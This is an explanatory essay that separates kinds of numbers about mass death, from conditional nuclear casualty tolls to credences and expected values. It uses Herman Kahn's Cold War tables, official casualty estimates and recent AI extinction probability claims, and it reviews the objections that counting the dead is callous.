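# Objections to putting numbers on mass death, from nuclear casualty tables to p(doom)

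## Death tolls, probabilities and expected lives: three kinds of number

Governments, scientists and private forecasters publish estimates of how many people a nuclear war would kill, how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to wipe out humanity, and how many lives a precaution can be expected to save. Critics have attacked such numbers since at least 1960, partly on moral grounds and partly because they doubt the evidence. But these are three different kinds of number, and an objection to one may not apply to another.

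In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn published a table of death tolls that the United States might suffer in a nuclear war, headed "Tragic But Distinguishable Postwar States". The lowest entry was two million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher*. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his estimate of the probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

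Neither of these two figures can be called worse than the other, because they measure different things. Kahn's two million is the number of people who would die if a certain sort of war broke out, and his table doesn't give the probability of that war. Hubinger's figure is a probability, and he didn't need to add a death toll because the outcome he was estimating is the death of everyone.

Kahn was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. The table appeared in *On Thermonuclear War*, which grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies (Wohlstetter 2010, *Herman Kahn*). Kahn wanted readers to see that "disasters come in very different sizes", a phrase quoted in an essay from the Hoover Institution.

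Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Some of these companies' leaders and employees say openly that the technology could end in catastrophe, and Anthropic has long presented itself as the company most concerned with safety (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but he also said that "the risk from present models is low", the British radio station Gaydio reported.

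### A toll, a chance and a product

A *conditional death toll* is an estimate of how many people would die if a stated event happened. Quoting the toll without the event leaves out most of the information, because very different attacks can produce the same figure. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified US documents, describes an official study of an imagined Soviet attack in 1961. In it, 553 nuclear weapons with a total yield above 2,000 megatons explode on the United States, and about 50 million people out of 179 million die. Burr (2023) reports a similar toll for a different war, which Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described to President Kennedy in 1962. If the United States struck first in 1968 and 100 Soviet missiles survived, those missiles could directly kill roughly 50 million people if fired at American cities.

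A toll also depends on which deaths the estimator counts. McNamara's figure covered direct fatalities. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War* (1979), a study for the US Senate, also considered economic, social and political disruption, and concluded that the effects nobody can calculate are at least as important as those that analysts try to calculate.

A *probability of catastrophe* is a different sort of claim. People can get a probability for dice or car accidents by counting how often the thing happens, but nobody can count past cases of AI killing everyone. Hubinger's figure is a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. A credence of 10% means being about as confident of the event as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Kahn and Irwin Mann drew this distinction in a passage that Kahn submitted to Congress, printed in the Joint Committee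 on Atomic Energy's *Biological and Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (1959). They separated the uncertainty of "honest" gambling devices from the uncertainty that arises because people start from different assumptions and are often ignorant. They wrote that an individual can put a number on the chance of war, but a group will usually find no useful consensus on it. In their view, the best one can normally do is set limits between which most reasonable people agree the probability lies.

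In the AI debate, such a credence is usually called p(doom), but people define doom differently. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). The wider meanings come close to *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be an existential catastrophe even if billions of people survived. Kahn's wars could kill tens of millions without being existential catastrophes. He told Congress that a thermonuclear war would be a limited catastrophe, though perhaps an unprecedented one.

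The third number combines the other two. To get an *expected value*, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If there is a 10% chance that 10 million people die and a 90% chance that nobody does, the expected number of deaths is

0.10 × 10 million + 0.90 × 0 = 1 million.

"Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. Nobody expects a million deaths in the ordinary sense, since on these assumptions either 10 million people die or none do. The figure is mainly useful for comparing courses of action.

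Any of these numbers can be right while the others are wrong. The estimate of 50 million may have been a good one even though the attack with 553 weapons never came, because it concerned what would happen if the attack did come. The absence of an attack in 1961 is also weak evidence about how likely the attack was, since a war with a 10% chance of happening fails to happen nine times out of ten.

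The error can instead be in the death toll. Nuclear explosions produce strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone. Kahn testified that a cautious forecast of strontium-90 contamination, made before bomb tests provided measurements, would have overstated the problem a hundredfold. A planner who believed that forecast could still have been right about the odds of war.

Expected values are odder because they can be right even when every number used to calculate them is wrong. The war above has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 10 million people, so its expected toll is one million deaths. An analyst who believes that the chance is 1% and the toll 100 million gets the same expected toll, but prepares for a war ten times as deadly. An analyst can also have the chance and toll of one war exactly right and still get the total wrong by forgetting a second war that might happen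 instead.

Multiplying a p(doom) by the world's population gives an expected death toll only if "doom" means that everyone dies. If a speaker's 20% includes futures in which people survive but no longer run their own affairs, then 20% of the world's population is not that speaker's expected death toll. Hubinger spoke of killing all humans, so Hubinger's figure can be multiplied in this way.

### The threshold

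Besides reporting an estimate to Kennedy, McNamara judged that 50 million American dead was not an "acceptable" level of damage, so he rejected the Air Force's proposal for a force able to strike first. This is a fourth kind of number, a *threshold*, meaning how many deaths, or how much risk of them, someone would accept for the sake of something else.

People often mistake an estimate of harm for the level of harm the estimator would accept. A strategist who calculates that a war would kill 20 million people sounds to many listeners like someone prepared to lose 20 million, and a researcher who gives a 10% chance of extinction sounds like someone content to take that risk. Either impression may be correct, but it can't be inferred from the estimate alone.

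These numbers differ in what could show them to be wrong. An estimate of deaths has a right answer, even if nobody ever learns it, and it should change with better data on blast, shelter or fallout. A credence should also change with evidence. But two people can agree on every fact and probability and still disagree about a threshold, because one thinks a given risk is worth running and the other doesn't, and no measurement could show either of them to be wrong. Facts do bear on thresholds, since what someone will accept depends on the alternatives. Facts alone can't set a threshold, though, because someone must also decide how to weigh the deaths against the benefits of taking the risk.

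Kahn asked audiences whether they would prefer a missile force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, or a force that was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. According to Wohlstetter, most people chose the force that was safe from accidents. Everyone who answered took the 1% as given, so the question isolated how they weighed the two dangers.

Kahn suggested to the congressional committee that after a nuclear war the country might have to grade food by its strontium content, keep the cleanest for children and pregnant women, and sell dirtier grades cheaply to other adults. The strontium in milk can be measured and the bone cancers it would cause can be estimated, but neither figure determines which grade a parent should accept. A senior official of the Atomic Energy Commission asked Kahn how much the price would differ between the second and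 third grades. Kahn guessed five or ten cents a quart; the official thought nobody would buy the dirtier grade unless it was at least $50 a quart cheaper. They were guessing what contamination other people would tolerate, and could have disagreed about that even if they agreed on every measurement. Kahn told the committee that the technical information was hardly in dispute: "It is how you feel about it." He said Congress and the public had to be involved in setting postwar standards.

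The line is less clear in practice. Kahn's hundredfold error in the strontium forecast came partly from caution, because a careful forecaster who was unsure of the biology would have added a factor of ten on the pessimistic side. How far to lean towards safety is a value judgement, and a number that looked purely technical would have included it. So it is fair to ask whether the maker of any estimate meant it as a best guess or a safe one.

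### Eight million expected lives

In October 2026 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote about joining the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, argues that such work is surely worth doing if it can cut the probability that AI causes extinction "by 0.1%", because "the expected number of lives saved is over eight million".

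The arithmetic takes one step. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and

0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.

This calculation works only if "0.1%" means 0.1 percentage points, such as a drop from 10% to 9.9%. If it meant a thousandth of the existing risk, a 10% risk would fall only to 9.99%, and the expected saving would be 820,000 lives.

If the reduction is read in percentage points, the starting risk doesn't affect the result. Lowering the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.9% reduces expected deaths from 820 million to 811.8 million, and lowering it from 1% to 0.9% reduces them from 82 million to 73.8 million. The difference is 8.2 million in both cases. Someone who thinks Hubinger's figure is absurdly high can therefore consistently accept Gowers's product, as long as the risk is at least 0.1% to begin with.

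The argument then depends on the reduction in risk, which Gowers supposes rather than shows. His calculation contains no evidence that mathematicians, or anyone else, can lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody could check afterwards either, because a world with a 10% risk would almost certainly look the same to survivors as one with a 9.9% risk. The 0.1% is a credence about the effect of an action, which is harder to form than a credence about the danger itself.

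The figure of 8.2 million lives saved is an average over possible outcomes, none of which saves that number of people. On the simplest reading, the work has one chance in 1,000 of saving all 8.2 billion people and 999 chances in 1,000 of making no difference to whether humanity survives. This gamble has the same expected value as rescuing 8.2 million people for certain. Many people would prefer the certain rescue, but others would prefer the gamble because they think losing everyone is worse than losing the same number of lives in separate disasters, since nobody is left to carry on. Comparing expected values cannot settle this disagreement, because the comparison is valid only if the average number of lives saved is all that matters.

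"Surely that's worth doing" doesn't follow from the product alone. It also depends on what the work requires and what else the same people might do with their time. The conclusion is easy to accept here, since a few mathematicians' careers are little to give up for eight million lives. It is harder to accept when the proposed precaution is expensive or when somebody else has to bear the burden.

Gowers's sum covers only people alive now. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority; in its strong form, the far future is the most important feature of our choices today. Longtermists who count future people add everyone who would never be born if humanity died out. That may be many billions of people, so the same 0.1 percentage points can yield an expected number vastly larger than 8.2 million. The increase comes from a moral claim about people who do not yet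 exist and a guess at how many there could be.

### What critics and defenders dispute

Arguments over all these numbers come back to three questions. One is whether the numbers signal callousness, either because only a cold person would produce them or because producing them makes people cold. Kahn's critics thought they did in 1960. A changed form of the charge appears in the AI debate, where Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, treats Hubinger's probability as a threat. The number alone doesn't support this charge because, as already explained, an estimate is not a threshold. The charge is stronger when it rests on what the person goes on to do.

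A larger death toll may not make people respond more strongly to a danger. The psychology paper *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* opens with the Nobel laureate Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would risk death for one suffering man yet could talk impersonally about the destruction of whole cities, and who admitted to being "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million". The same paper describes activists who set out 38,000 pairs of shoes around the Capitol instead of handing Congress a statistic. Probabilities may affect people differently from tolls. Hubinger's figure reached a very wide public in September 2026, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributes much of the episode's force to who was speaking, so the episode is weak evidence about the effect of the number itself.

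The remaining objection, that the figures claim a precision nobody has, applies more to some kinds of number than to others. A conditional toll can draw on weapons tests and census data, at least for the direct effects. A probability of extinction has no such data behind it, and an expected value has the weaknesses of both. Kahn argued that numbers were the only accurate way to communicate even an intuition, but conceded that they might give "an appearance of great certainty". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the chance of doom at 10% to 20%. In the interview that Scribner quotes, Hinton also said that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

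## What Herman Kahn counted

Kahn's table of postwar states, on page 20 of *On Thermonuclear War*, has seven rows. Each pairs a number of American dead with the number of years Kahn thought the economy would need to recover.

| American dead | Years to economic recovery |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

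Below the last row, Kahn printed the question "Will the survivors envy the dead?" The United States had about 180 million people at the time, so roughly one American in nine would survive in the scenario that row describes.

Kahn used the rows to argue for preparation. Suppose the country's defenses would limit deaths in a war to 40 million. If the government lets those defenses decay and the war kills 80 million, Kahn wrote, the country suffers a second, unnecessary disaster almost as bad as the first. If the government instead spends a few billion dollars and limits deaths to 20 million, it has done "something vastly worth doing", although the survivors "will not dance in the streets".

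Kahn's argument works only if nuclear wars really can differ in size and a government can influence that size. His table has no probabilities, so it can't show how much to spend. Spending $4 billion to save 20 million people comes to $200 a life if war is certain. If the chance of war is 1 in 100, the same money saves an expected 200,000 lives at $20,000 each.

Many educated people in 1959 thought all nuclear wars would be equally destructive. At the hearings of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Senator Clinton Anderson recalled asking a very able scientist how such a war would end. The scientist said he wanted a cavern in Anderson's state where he could hide one plane and one bomb, so that three days into the war he could look for the last person alive and drop the bomb on him. "It is not like that at all, so far as we can tell," Kahn replied. He had also brought a statement by 52 Nobel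 laureates, who said that nations unwilling to renounce force would "cease to exist", and he complained that they had written this instead of predicting damage. Kahn thought the public understood differences in scale better than the experts did. According to Wohlstetter, he believed that people in the early 1950s had trouble distinguishing a war with 2 million dead from one with 100 million, but could do so by the end of the decade.

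The recovery times have weaker support. Kahn's group at RAND divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 or 100 largest cities and a "B country" of everything else, which had well over 100 million people and a great deal of wealth. The group calculated that if an enemy destroyed the A country completely, the B country could survive and rebuild it in about ten years. Kahn told the committee that "we have no faith in that calculation", that he couldn't say whether it was optimistic or pessimistic, and that it was the best they could do.

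Kahn's one large historical case was the Soviet Union, which lost about a tenth of its people in the Second World War and, by its own account, a third of its wealth. Kahn said it had recovered by 1951. This is evidence that a modern state can absorb enormous losses, but the Soviet losses came over four years rather than a few days, and the survivors didn't have to farm radioactive land.

The table also pairs each death toll with a recovery time, though the two can vary independently. If Americans evacuated their big cities before the bombs fell, few people might die, but by the RAND calculation rebuilding would still take ten years, which the table pairs with 20 million dead. A single column of deaths can't represent a war that spares people and destroys buildings, or the reverse, and civil defense is largely a choice between such wars.

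In *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* (2011), a blogger who admires Kahn argues that the table supports restraint once a war has begun. Recovery takes a hundred times longer in the last row than in the first, and much of the difference comes from damage to cities, so both sides have a strong reason to attack only military targets. This reading fits Kahn's other writing, and it means that people who thought shelters were useless could still have valued the table.

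### Would the survivors envy the dead?

Kahn answered that most would not. He wrote that a war would greatly increase human tragedy but would allow "normal and happy lives for the majority of survivors and their descendants". He told the committee more bluntly that if an enemy killed a third of the American population and did nothing else, the other two-thirds "would not commit suicide", but would bury their dead, mourn, and go on.

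Kahn's answer depends heavily on the words "did nothing else". His group had studied fallout, the loss of the cities and the loss of a third of the people separately, but never all at once, along with burned forests and the loss of more birds than insects, or the reverse. Kahn thought such combinations would probably not be crucial in an attack of the size the committee was studying, a belief he described as "not strongly held, but moderately strongly held". He was certain that they were very important for a larger attack. His answer is therefore best supported for the upper rows of the table and weakest for the lower ones, where the question about envying the dead matters most.

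He thought the country could get through a war in the near future, but said nobody knew whether it could get through one thirty years later, even after spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Answering just some of the relevant questions would cost $200 million.

Kahn's group had worked out the food problem in detail. The blog post *Herman Kahn in fact and fiction* sets out the calculation. Under the peacetime safety limit for strontium-90 in bone, the strontium from ten megatons of fission, spread evenly over American farmland, would have ruled out farming for decades. Kahn allowed a factor of ten for decay and weathering and another factor of ten for the unevenness of fallout, which raised the threshold to a thousand megatons. He still thought the calculation misleading, because the survivors of a war would not keep to peacetime limits.

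He proposed four grades of food instead. Food A would leave no more than 50 to 100 "strontium units" in a child's bones, and only children and pregnant women could have it. (A strontium unit is a trillionth of a curie of radioactivity per gram of calcium.) Food B would be ten times as contaminated and available to everyone, but expensive. Food C would be ten times as contaminated as Food B, and cheap. Kahn estimated that an adult living on Food C would receive about 20 roentgens of radiation a year in the bones and would probably lose less than a year of life expectancy. He guessed that an insurance company wouldn't raise that person's premium very much.

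Food D, another ten times worse, was for people over 40 or 50. Kahn reasoned that older people absorb little strontium and that the cancer takes 20 or 30 years to develop, so they would die of something else first. Food C corresponds to 10 microcuries of strontium per kilogram of calcium in new bone, so Food D corresponds to 100. Kahn had just told the committee that nobody had ever traced a bone cancer to less than the equivalent of 20 to 30 microcuries. Food D is well above that level and is tolerable only because of older people's age and slow absorption. Giving them the worst food reduces the number of cancers from a given stock. Kahn said he was no doctor and offered the grades only for discussion.

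Kahn wanted the government to set and publish such standards before a war. If officials announced them afterwards, people would suspect that the government was calling the food safe only because it had nothing else to offer.

Kahn treated genetic damage similarly. In a RAND paper of the same year, *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence*, Kahn (1960) listed it with postwar medical problems and long-term recuperation among the risks a decision-maker might weigh in choosing whether to go to war. In the book he started from peacetime, when about 4% of children are born with serious defects. A war might raise that to 5%, and later generations would continue to suffer smaller harm. At the late-1950s rate of four million American births a year, one percentage point is 40,000 children a year. Kahn called this a large penalty but a long way from annihilation. He added that American leaders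 might accept a high risk of it if the alternative was giving up Europe to the Soviet Union. Within a few lines, he moved from estimating harm to guessing how much of it leaders would accept.

Carbon-14, another product of nuclear explosions, would still be causing genetic damage 10,000 years after the war. Kahn called that "a horrible thing to think of", but he thought it was better for the damage to be slow, because he was counting what a society could survive rather than the total number of victims. If carbon-14 did the same damage in 20 years, a really big war could give a single generation thousands of roentgens, and no country could face that. Spreading the harm over hundreds of generations may not reduce the number of people it hurts, but it leaves each generation able to carry on.

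### How many deaths for Europe?

The book's best-known number, after those in the table, is a threshold. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, as a last resort by attacking the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons even if no bomb had fallen on America. The Soviet Union would then strike back with whatever it had left. Kahn called the threat of such an American attack Type II deterrence; Type I was the threat to retaliate for a direct attack on the United States. Type II deterrence works only if Soviet leaders believe that Americans would accept the Soviet retaliation.

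Kahn asked Americans whether the United States should retaliate against a Soviet attack on Europe if doing so would lead to the death of every American. Almost everyone said it should not. He then asked how many American deaths they would accept. He reported that after about fifteen minutes of discussion, most answers fell between 10 million and 60 million (a third of the population), with more of them towards the upper end.

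The people Kahn asked were not predicting that 60 million Americans would die, and Kahn was not recommending that number. His survey was very informal. He didn't describe a sample, and he mostly lectured to experts. Fifteen minutes of talking with him may also have changed some of their answers.

When Kahn asked Europeans how many deaths they thought Americans would accept, they gave lower figures, between 2 million and 20 million. Their estimates mattered to him because a promise to defend an ally protects nobody if neither the ally nor the enemy believes it. He told Congress that he had no feeling at all about the Soviet estimate of American resolve.

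Civil defense could make the promise to Europe believable again. Shelters that cut the deaths in a Soviet counterblow from 80 million to 40 million would bring the toll within the range that Kahn's Americans said they could accept. Without such measures, Kahn warned in an extract published in 1960, the United States would in effect have signed a nonaggression treaty "with almost 200,000,000 American hostages to guarantee performance". Anyone who feared nuclear war above all could object that if the population were safe enough to make the threat believable, a president could also carry it out. Kahn accepted that many people felt uneasy about having a credible ability to start a war, but he thought giving it up was "close to irresponsible", because disputes between states tend to escalate when no threat holds them back.

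Robert McNamara set a lower threshold than many of Kahn's respondents. In 1962 he told Kennedy that 50 million American dead was not acceptable, and he was considering just this kind of war, with the United States striking first. The estimates soon exceeded even the upper figure. *Cold War estimates of deaths in nuclear conflict* (Burr, 2023) describes a 1967 government report which found that a Soviet first strike could have killed 48 million Americans in 1964 and could kill 91 million by 1968. A damaged Soviet force striking back would kill fewer people than a first strike, but the trend was the one Kahn had feared in 1959, when he told Congress that under current programs the United States would not go to war for Europe in six to ten years.

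### The secret counts

While Kahn was lecturing, officials with access to the war plans were making larger counts in secret. The National Security Council's Net Evaluation Subcommittee produced the 1958 study in which a Soviet attack kills 50 million Americans. It also covered the American reply, which would hit every city of more than 25,000 people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Burr puts the deaths from that reply at 71 million at once and 196 million after thirty days, out of a population of 952 million. The subcommittee concluded that "the balance of strength would be on the side of the United States".

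In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, estimated how many people would die if a conflict over West Berlin led the United States to carry out its full war plan. An attack with every available weapon would kill about 108 million of the 217 million people in the Soviet Union. If only the bombers and missiles on alert took part, about 80 million would die. Including Chinese deaths, the full attack would kill 212 million people.

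Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then working on nuclear strategy at RAND and in the Pentagon. In 1961 he drafted a question that went to the Joint Chiefs in Kennedy's name, asking how many people their plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. They quickly answered that 275 million would die at first, and that injuries and fallout would raise the total to 325 million within six months. Ellsberg then asked about the rest of the world. The Joint Chiefs added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps another 100 million among the allies in Western Europe whom the plan was supposed to defend, depending on the wind, and another 100 million or so in neutral countries near the Soviet bloc. The total was about 600 million, or a fifth of everyone then alive.

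The evidence for that total is Ellsberg's own account. Edgerton (2018) recounts in *Now it can be told* that Ellsberg copied many nuclear documents and meant to release them, but lost them in a tropical storm. Burr notes that historians haven't found the Joint Chiefs' reply, though many Pentagon records from the early 1960s remain unprocessed. The surviving 1961 report makes Ellsberg's account believable, because its figure of 212 million for the Soviet Union and China is of the same order as his 275 million.

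Most other totals can't be compared without knowing which countries and how many days they cover. *335 Million Dead If America Launched A Massive Nuclear War on Russia* (Mizokami, 2019), for example, gives the toll for a hypothetical 1962 attack on the Soviet Union, China and their satellites, and counts only the first 72 hours. American officials who prepared a study for arms talks in 1969 admitted that they had underestimated the toll because they counted only deaths from blast and ignored radiation and mass fires.

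Kahn's table counts only American deaths, while the Joint Chiefs' figures count the foreigners that American forces planned to kill in the same sort of war. According to Burr, the government kept its horrifying estimates classified for decades and released them only in the 1990s and later.

### Why Kahn got the blame

Secrecy explains much of this. Reviewers could not read the Net Evaluation report, whereas Kahn published a popular book under his own name, and those who found it monstrous could accuse him personally.

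But some official counts were public. In June 1959, according to the newspaper report *Effect Of Atomic Warfare*, Representative Chet Holifield showed reporters charts of the probable results of an attack on 224 American targets with 260 atomic weapons. Two days after the attack, radiation would cover almost all of the eastern half of the country. Holifield's committee then held five days of public hearings on the details. Nobody based a film villain on Holifield, so publishing a count of the dead can't have been enough to cause the scandal.

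Holifield's charts were easy to read as a warning, but Kahn concluded that the country could fight such a war and recover from it, and that it should be ready to start one for the sake of its allies. His friends warned him, "Herman, you really shouldn't go around saying that people can fight and survive wars." They argued that by the time the public had absorbed the idea, better weapons would have made it false. Kahn thought they had no right to make that judgement for other people.

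Kahn's manner can't have helped. During testimony about bone cancer, two members of the committee began arguing over the name "sunshine unit", an earlier term for the strontium unit. Kahn declined to join in, joking that he already dealt with several controversial subjects and tried "to keep the number down".

Kahn's later book *Thinking About the Unthinkable* lists objections to work like his. The list, as excerpted by the Hudson Institute, includes the views that only the military or the government should think about such questions, in secret, and that outsiders who do so should keep their results from the public. These objections applied to Kahn but not to the Joint Chiefs, whose plan would have killed far more people than he listed in any row of his table.

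Critics attacked Kahn for publishing, but he had some sympathy with the case for privacy. He told Holifield that he would like to restrict the first discussion to 10,000 people if there were any way to do it. When Holifield asked why, Kahn said he wanted experts to settle the technical arguments before the headlines filled up with misinformation. He then conceded that this was neither completely possible nor even desirable in a democracy.

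Some officials who saw the secret figures were as shaken as Kahn's readers. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles didn't believe a 1955 briefing on what thermonuclear weapons would do, and his staff had to arrange a second one. Richard Nixon's alarm at the casualty estimates helped lead to a 1974 directive calling for smaller attack options. But these reactions stayed inside the government, and the planners never became famous.

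### "Megadeath" and *Dr. Strangelove*

A megadeath is one million deaths. Dictionaries trace the word to 1953, and reference works often credit Kahn with inventing it. It would have suited his table, which runs from 2 million deaths to 160 million, but it reportedly appears nowhere in *On Thermonuclear War*, and Kahn said that analysts didn't use it. His denial is hard to check because nobody recorded analysts' informal conversations. The official language that Burr quotes is duller, with phrases such as "direct fatalities" and "collateral damage". By the 1960s, critics were calling Kahn and his colleagues "megadeath intellectuals", and a film had used the word.

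Stanley Kubrick started reading heavily about nuclear strategy in 1962. He planned a realistic thriller but ended up making a comedy, *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), in which an American general sends his bombers to attack the Soviet Union without the president's permission. In the Pentagon's War Room, another general, Buck Turgidson, has a binder titled "World Targets in Megadeaths". Turgidson urges the president to follow up with an all-out attack. He says the choice is between "two admittedly regrettable, but nevertheless distinguishable, postwar environments", one with 20 million dead and the other with 150 million.

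The joke is very close to the heading of Kahn's table, but Kahn used the comparison on page 20 to argue for shelters and better planning, while Turgidson uses it to argue for an all-out attack. The parody is partly fair, because elsewhere in the book Kahn wanted the United States to have a believable threat to strike first. Still, someone who saw only the film would think the table was a case for starting a war.

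Kubrick took the film's Doomsday Machine from the same book, in which Kahn imagined a device that would automatically destroy the world if an enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn tested the idea against six qualities a deterrent should have, which Wohlstetter lists as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, safe from accidents and controllable. The machine does well on most of them but fails on control. Kahn rejected it because a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". In the film, the Soviet Union has built one but hasn't yet told anybody. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, points out, as Kahn could have, that a secret Doomsday Machine deters no one. Strangelove has also commissioned a study of the device from the "Bland Corporation".

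Near the end of the film, Strangelove proposes sending several hundred thousand people down mineshafts, with a computer selecting them by youth, health, fertility and useful skills. The president asks whether the survivors would be so grief-stricken that they envied the dead. Kahn had asked the same question in print four years earlier, and had also worked out which food people should eat according to their age.

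People continued to identify Kahn with Dr. Strangelove. About five years after the book appeared, a critic in The New York Review of Books wrote that "he is Dr. Strangelove" and described him "plotting 'megadeaths' on computers deep in the bowels of the Pentagon". But Kahn had done the work for his book at RAND and at Princeton. The men who did plot deaths on that scale worked in the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska.

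Ellsberg's disclosures make Strangelove an even odder choice of villain. In *Dr. Strangelove*, a disobedient general starts the war, and Strangelove only comments on it. Ellsberg found that real commanders had authority to start a nuclear war if they lost contact with the president, and that no message existed to recall the bombers once they had been ordered to attack. Edgerton concludes that the film's plot was "utterly plausible".

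## The charge that counting the dead is callous, and Kahn's reply

In 1961 James R. Newman, a mathematician and an editor of Scientific American, reviewed Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". *The Great Deterrent Dialogue* (1963), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes that phrase and Newman's charge of "bloodthirsty irrationality", but says the physicist Ralph Lapp was closer to the truth when he classified Kahn as a "disarmamentor".

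Kahn answered his critics at length the next year in *In Defense of Thinking*, a chapter of *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (Kahn, 1962). He complained that many of them ignored whether his views were correct and asked whether anyone should have written such a book at all. He began with Victorian England, where traffickers forced thousands of girls into brothels, and argued that the trade lasted so long partly because people could not talk about it openly. He admitted that silence is sometimes better. Most people avoid dwelling on their own death, and he thought that was good, since dwelling on it wouldn't prevent it. So his defense depends on whether thinking about nuclear war can make it less likely or less deadly.

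Critics have made the charge of callousness in four ways. Some say that only a callous person could do this work. Others say that neutral language wrongs the victims or numbs the speaker, that the method leaves morality out, or that grading catastrophes makes some of them look acceptable. Kahn answered some of these arguments much better than others.

### The argument from character

Newman's review is the most famous attack of this kind. The premise is that a decent person could not spend years calmly working out how tens of millions of people might die, and the conclusion is that Kahn, who did so, isn't decent and nobody should listen to him. Kahn summarized the argument as "Better no thought than evil thought". People still make it. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Marcus Raskin Nuclear Provocation Watchdog* says there is "definitely something wrong" with people who can contemplate such deaths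 for years on end.

Kahn compared the suspicion that a man who studies war must like war to the suspicion that a surgeon is a repressed sadist. He said the charge was generally false and would be irrelevant even if true, because a repressed sadist can still do useful surgery.

Kahn was right that a cruel person can make a correct estimate. But a surgeon's motives matter little partly because a hospital can count how many patients survive, and nobody could check Kahn's estimates that way. Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, complained that other researchers could not replicate Kahn's analysis because Kahn seemed to follow no principle in choosing his data. At various times Kahn put the toll of a "likely" attack anywhere between 2 million and 90 million. Some of that spread is legitimate, since different attacks kill different numbers. But readers who have to take an author's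 word for which attacks are likely can reasonably ask what the author wants them to believe.

Decent people can do such work, judging by the testimony of Carol Cohn, a feminist scholar and critic of the strategists. She attended a two-week workshop on nuclear strategy in 1984, then spent a year at a university center for defense analysts. In *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, Cohn (1987) described the men she met as "unusually endowed with charm, humor, intelligence, concern, and decency". She had no reason to flatter them, since she thought their work was fundamentally destructive. She observed only one community, but a few decent strategists are enough to refute the claim that only callous people can do the job.

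The critic David Bazelon (1963) offered another explanation of the strategists' calm. He wrote that the crazier the nuclear situation became, the more logical they sounded, and that this was "their way of being hysterical". On this view, their detachment was a symptom of fear. The idea seems hard to test, because a calm strategist and a visibly frightened one would both fit it.

Kahn conceded that the work took "an iron will or an unpleasant degree of detachment". Ideally an analyst would have "a disciplined empathy", but he thought the mind recoils from probing these problems deeply while staying constantly aware of the human tragedy.

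### Neutral language

Someone can accept that Kahn was a decent man and still object to the way he wrote. *Herman Kahn and the Bomb* (Wang 2014) says that his main purpose was "to create a vocabulary" in which people could discuss nuclear strategy "comfortably and easily". Critics object that it is disrespectful to talk about the deaths of millions as if they were an engineering problem, even if the talk has no further effect. They also object that people who talk this way gradually stop feeling what they are talking about. Evidence can bear on the second objection, but it can't settle the first.

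Kahn replied that nobody expects a surgery textbook to caption its illustrations "A particularly deplorable tumor". "One does not do research in a cathedral," he wrote. He thought awe was suitable for worship, but that analyzing or changing something required a factual and sometimes even colorful approach. If everyday language about nuclear war jarred on readers, he saw that as a reason to use it, because a realistic discussion ought to be disturbing.

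The comparison to surgery textbooks defends flat prose, but Kahn's prose was often not flat. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books recalled a scene from *On Thermonuclear War* in which one survivor tells another, who is vomiting, "Pull yourself together and get back to work!" because the sick man's dose was only ten roentgens. The reviewer called the book a landmark of unintentional sick humor. Surgery textbooks don't contain such passages, so the comparison doesn't answer readers who found them disrespectful to the victims.

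Cohn's study is the best evidence that using this language makes people less sensitive to the deaths it describes. The analysts she met called some weapons "clean bombs" because they release more of their energy as blast and less as radiation, even though the blast also kills people. They called the incineration of cities "countervalue attacks" and usually called human deaths "collateral damage".

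Cohn learned the vocabulary and discovered that "talking about nuclear weapons is fun". The words were quick and racy, and knowing them made her feel in control. The more she used them, the less nuclear war frightened her. She had arrived determined to keep the victims in mind, but found she could talk about the weapons for days without thinking of the people they would burn. For a while she tried asking questions in plain English, but the men treated her as ignorant or simpleminded and she gave up. She couldn't say "peace" without sounding like a soft-headed activist. The nearest respectable term was "strategic stability", which referred to the balance of weapons.

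In 1961 Kahn predicted that people with a strong revulsion against nuclear weapons were "hardly likely to lose their moral feeling" by reading a technical book. Cohn's experience counts against this prediction, though not decisively, because Kahn was talking about readers of one book and Cohn spent a year among professionals. She also kept her moral views, but she lost all awareness of the victims for days at a time and was aghast whenever she noticed.

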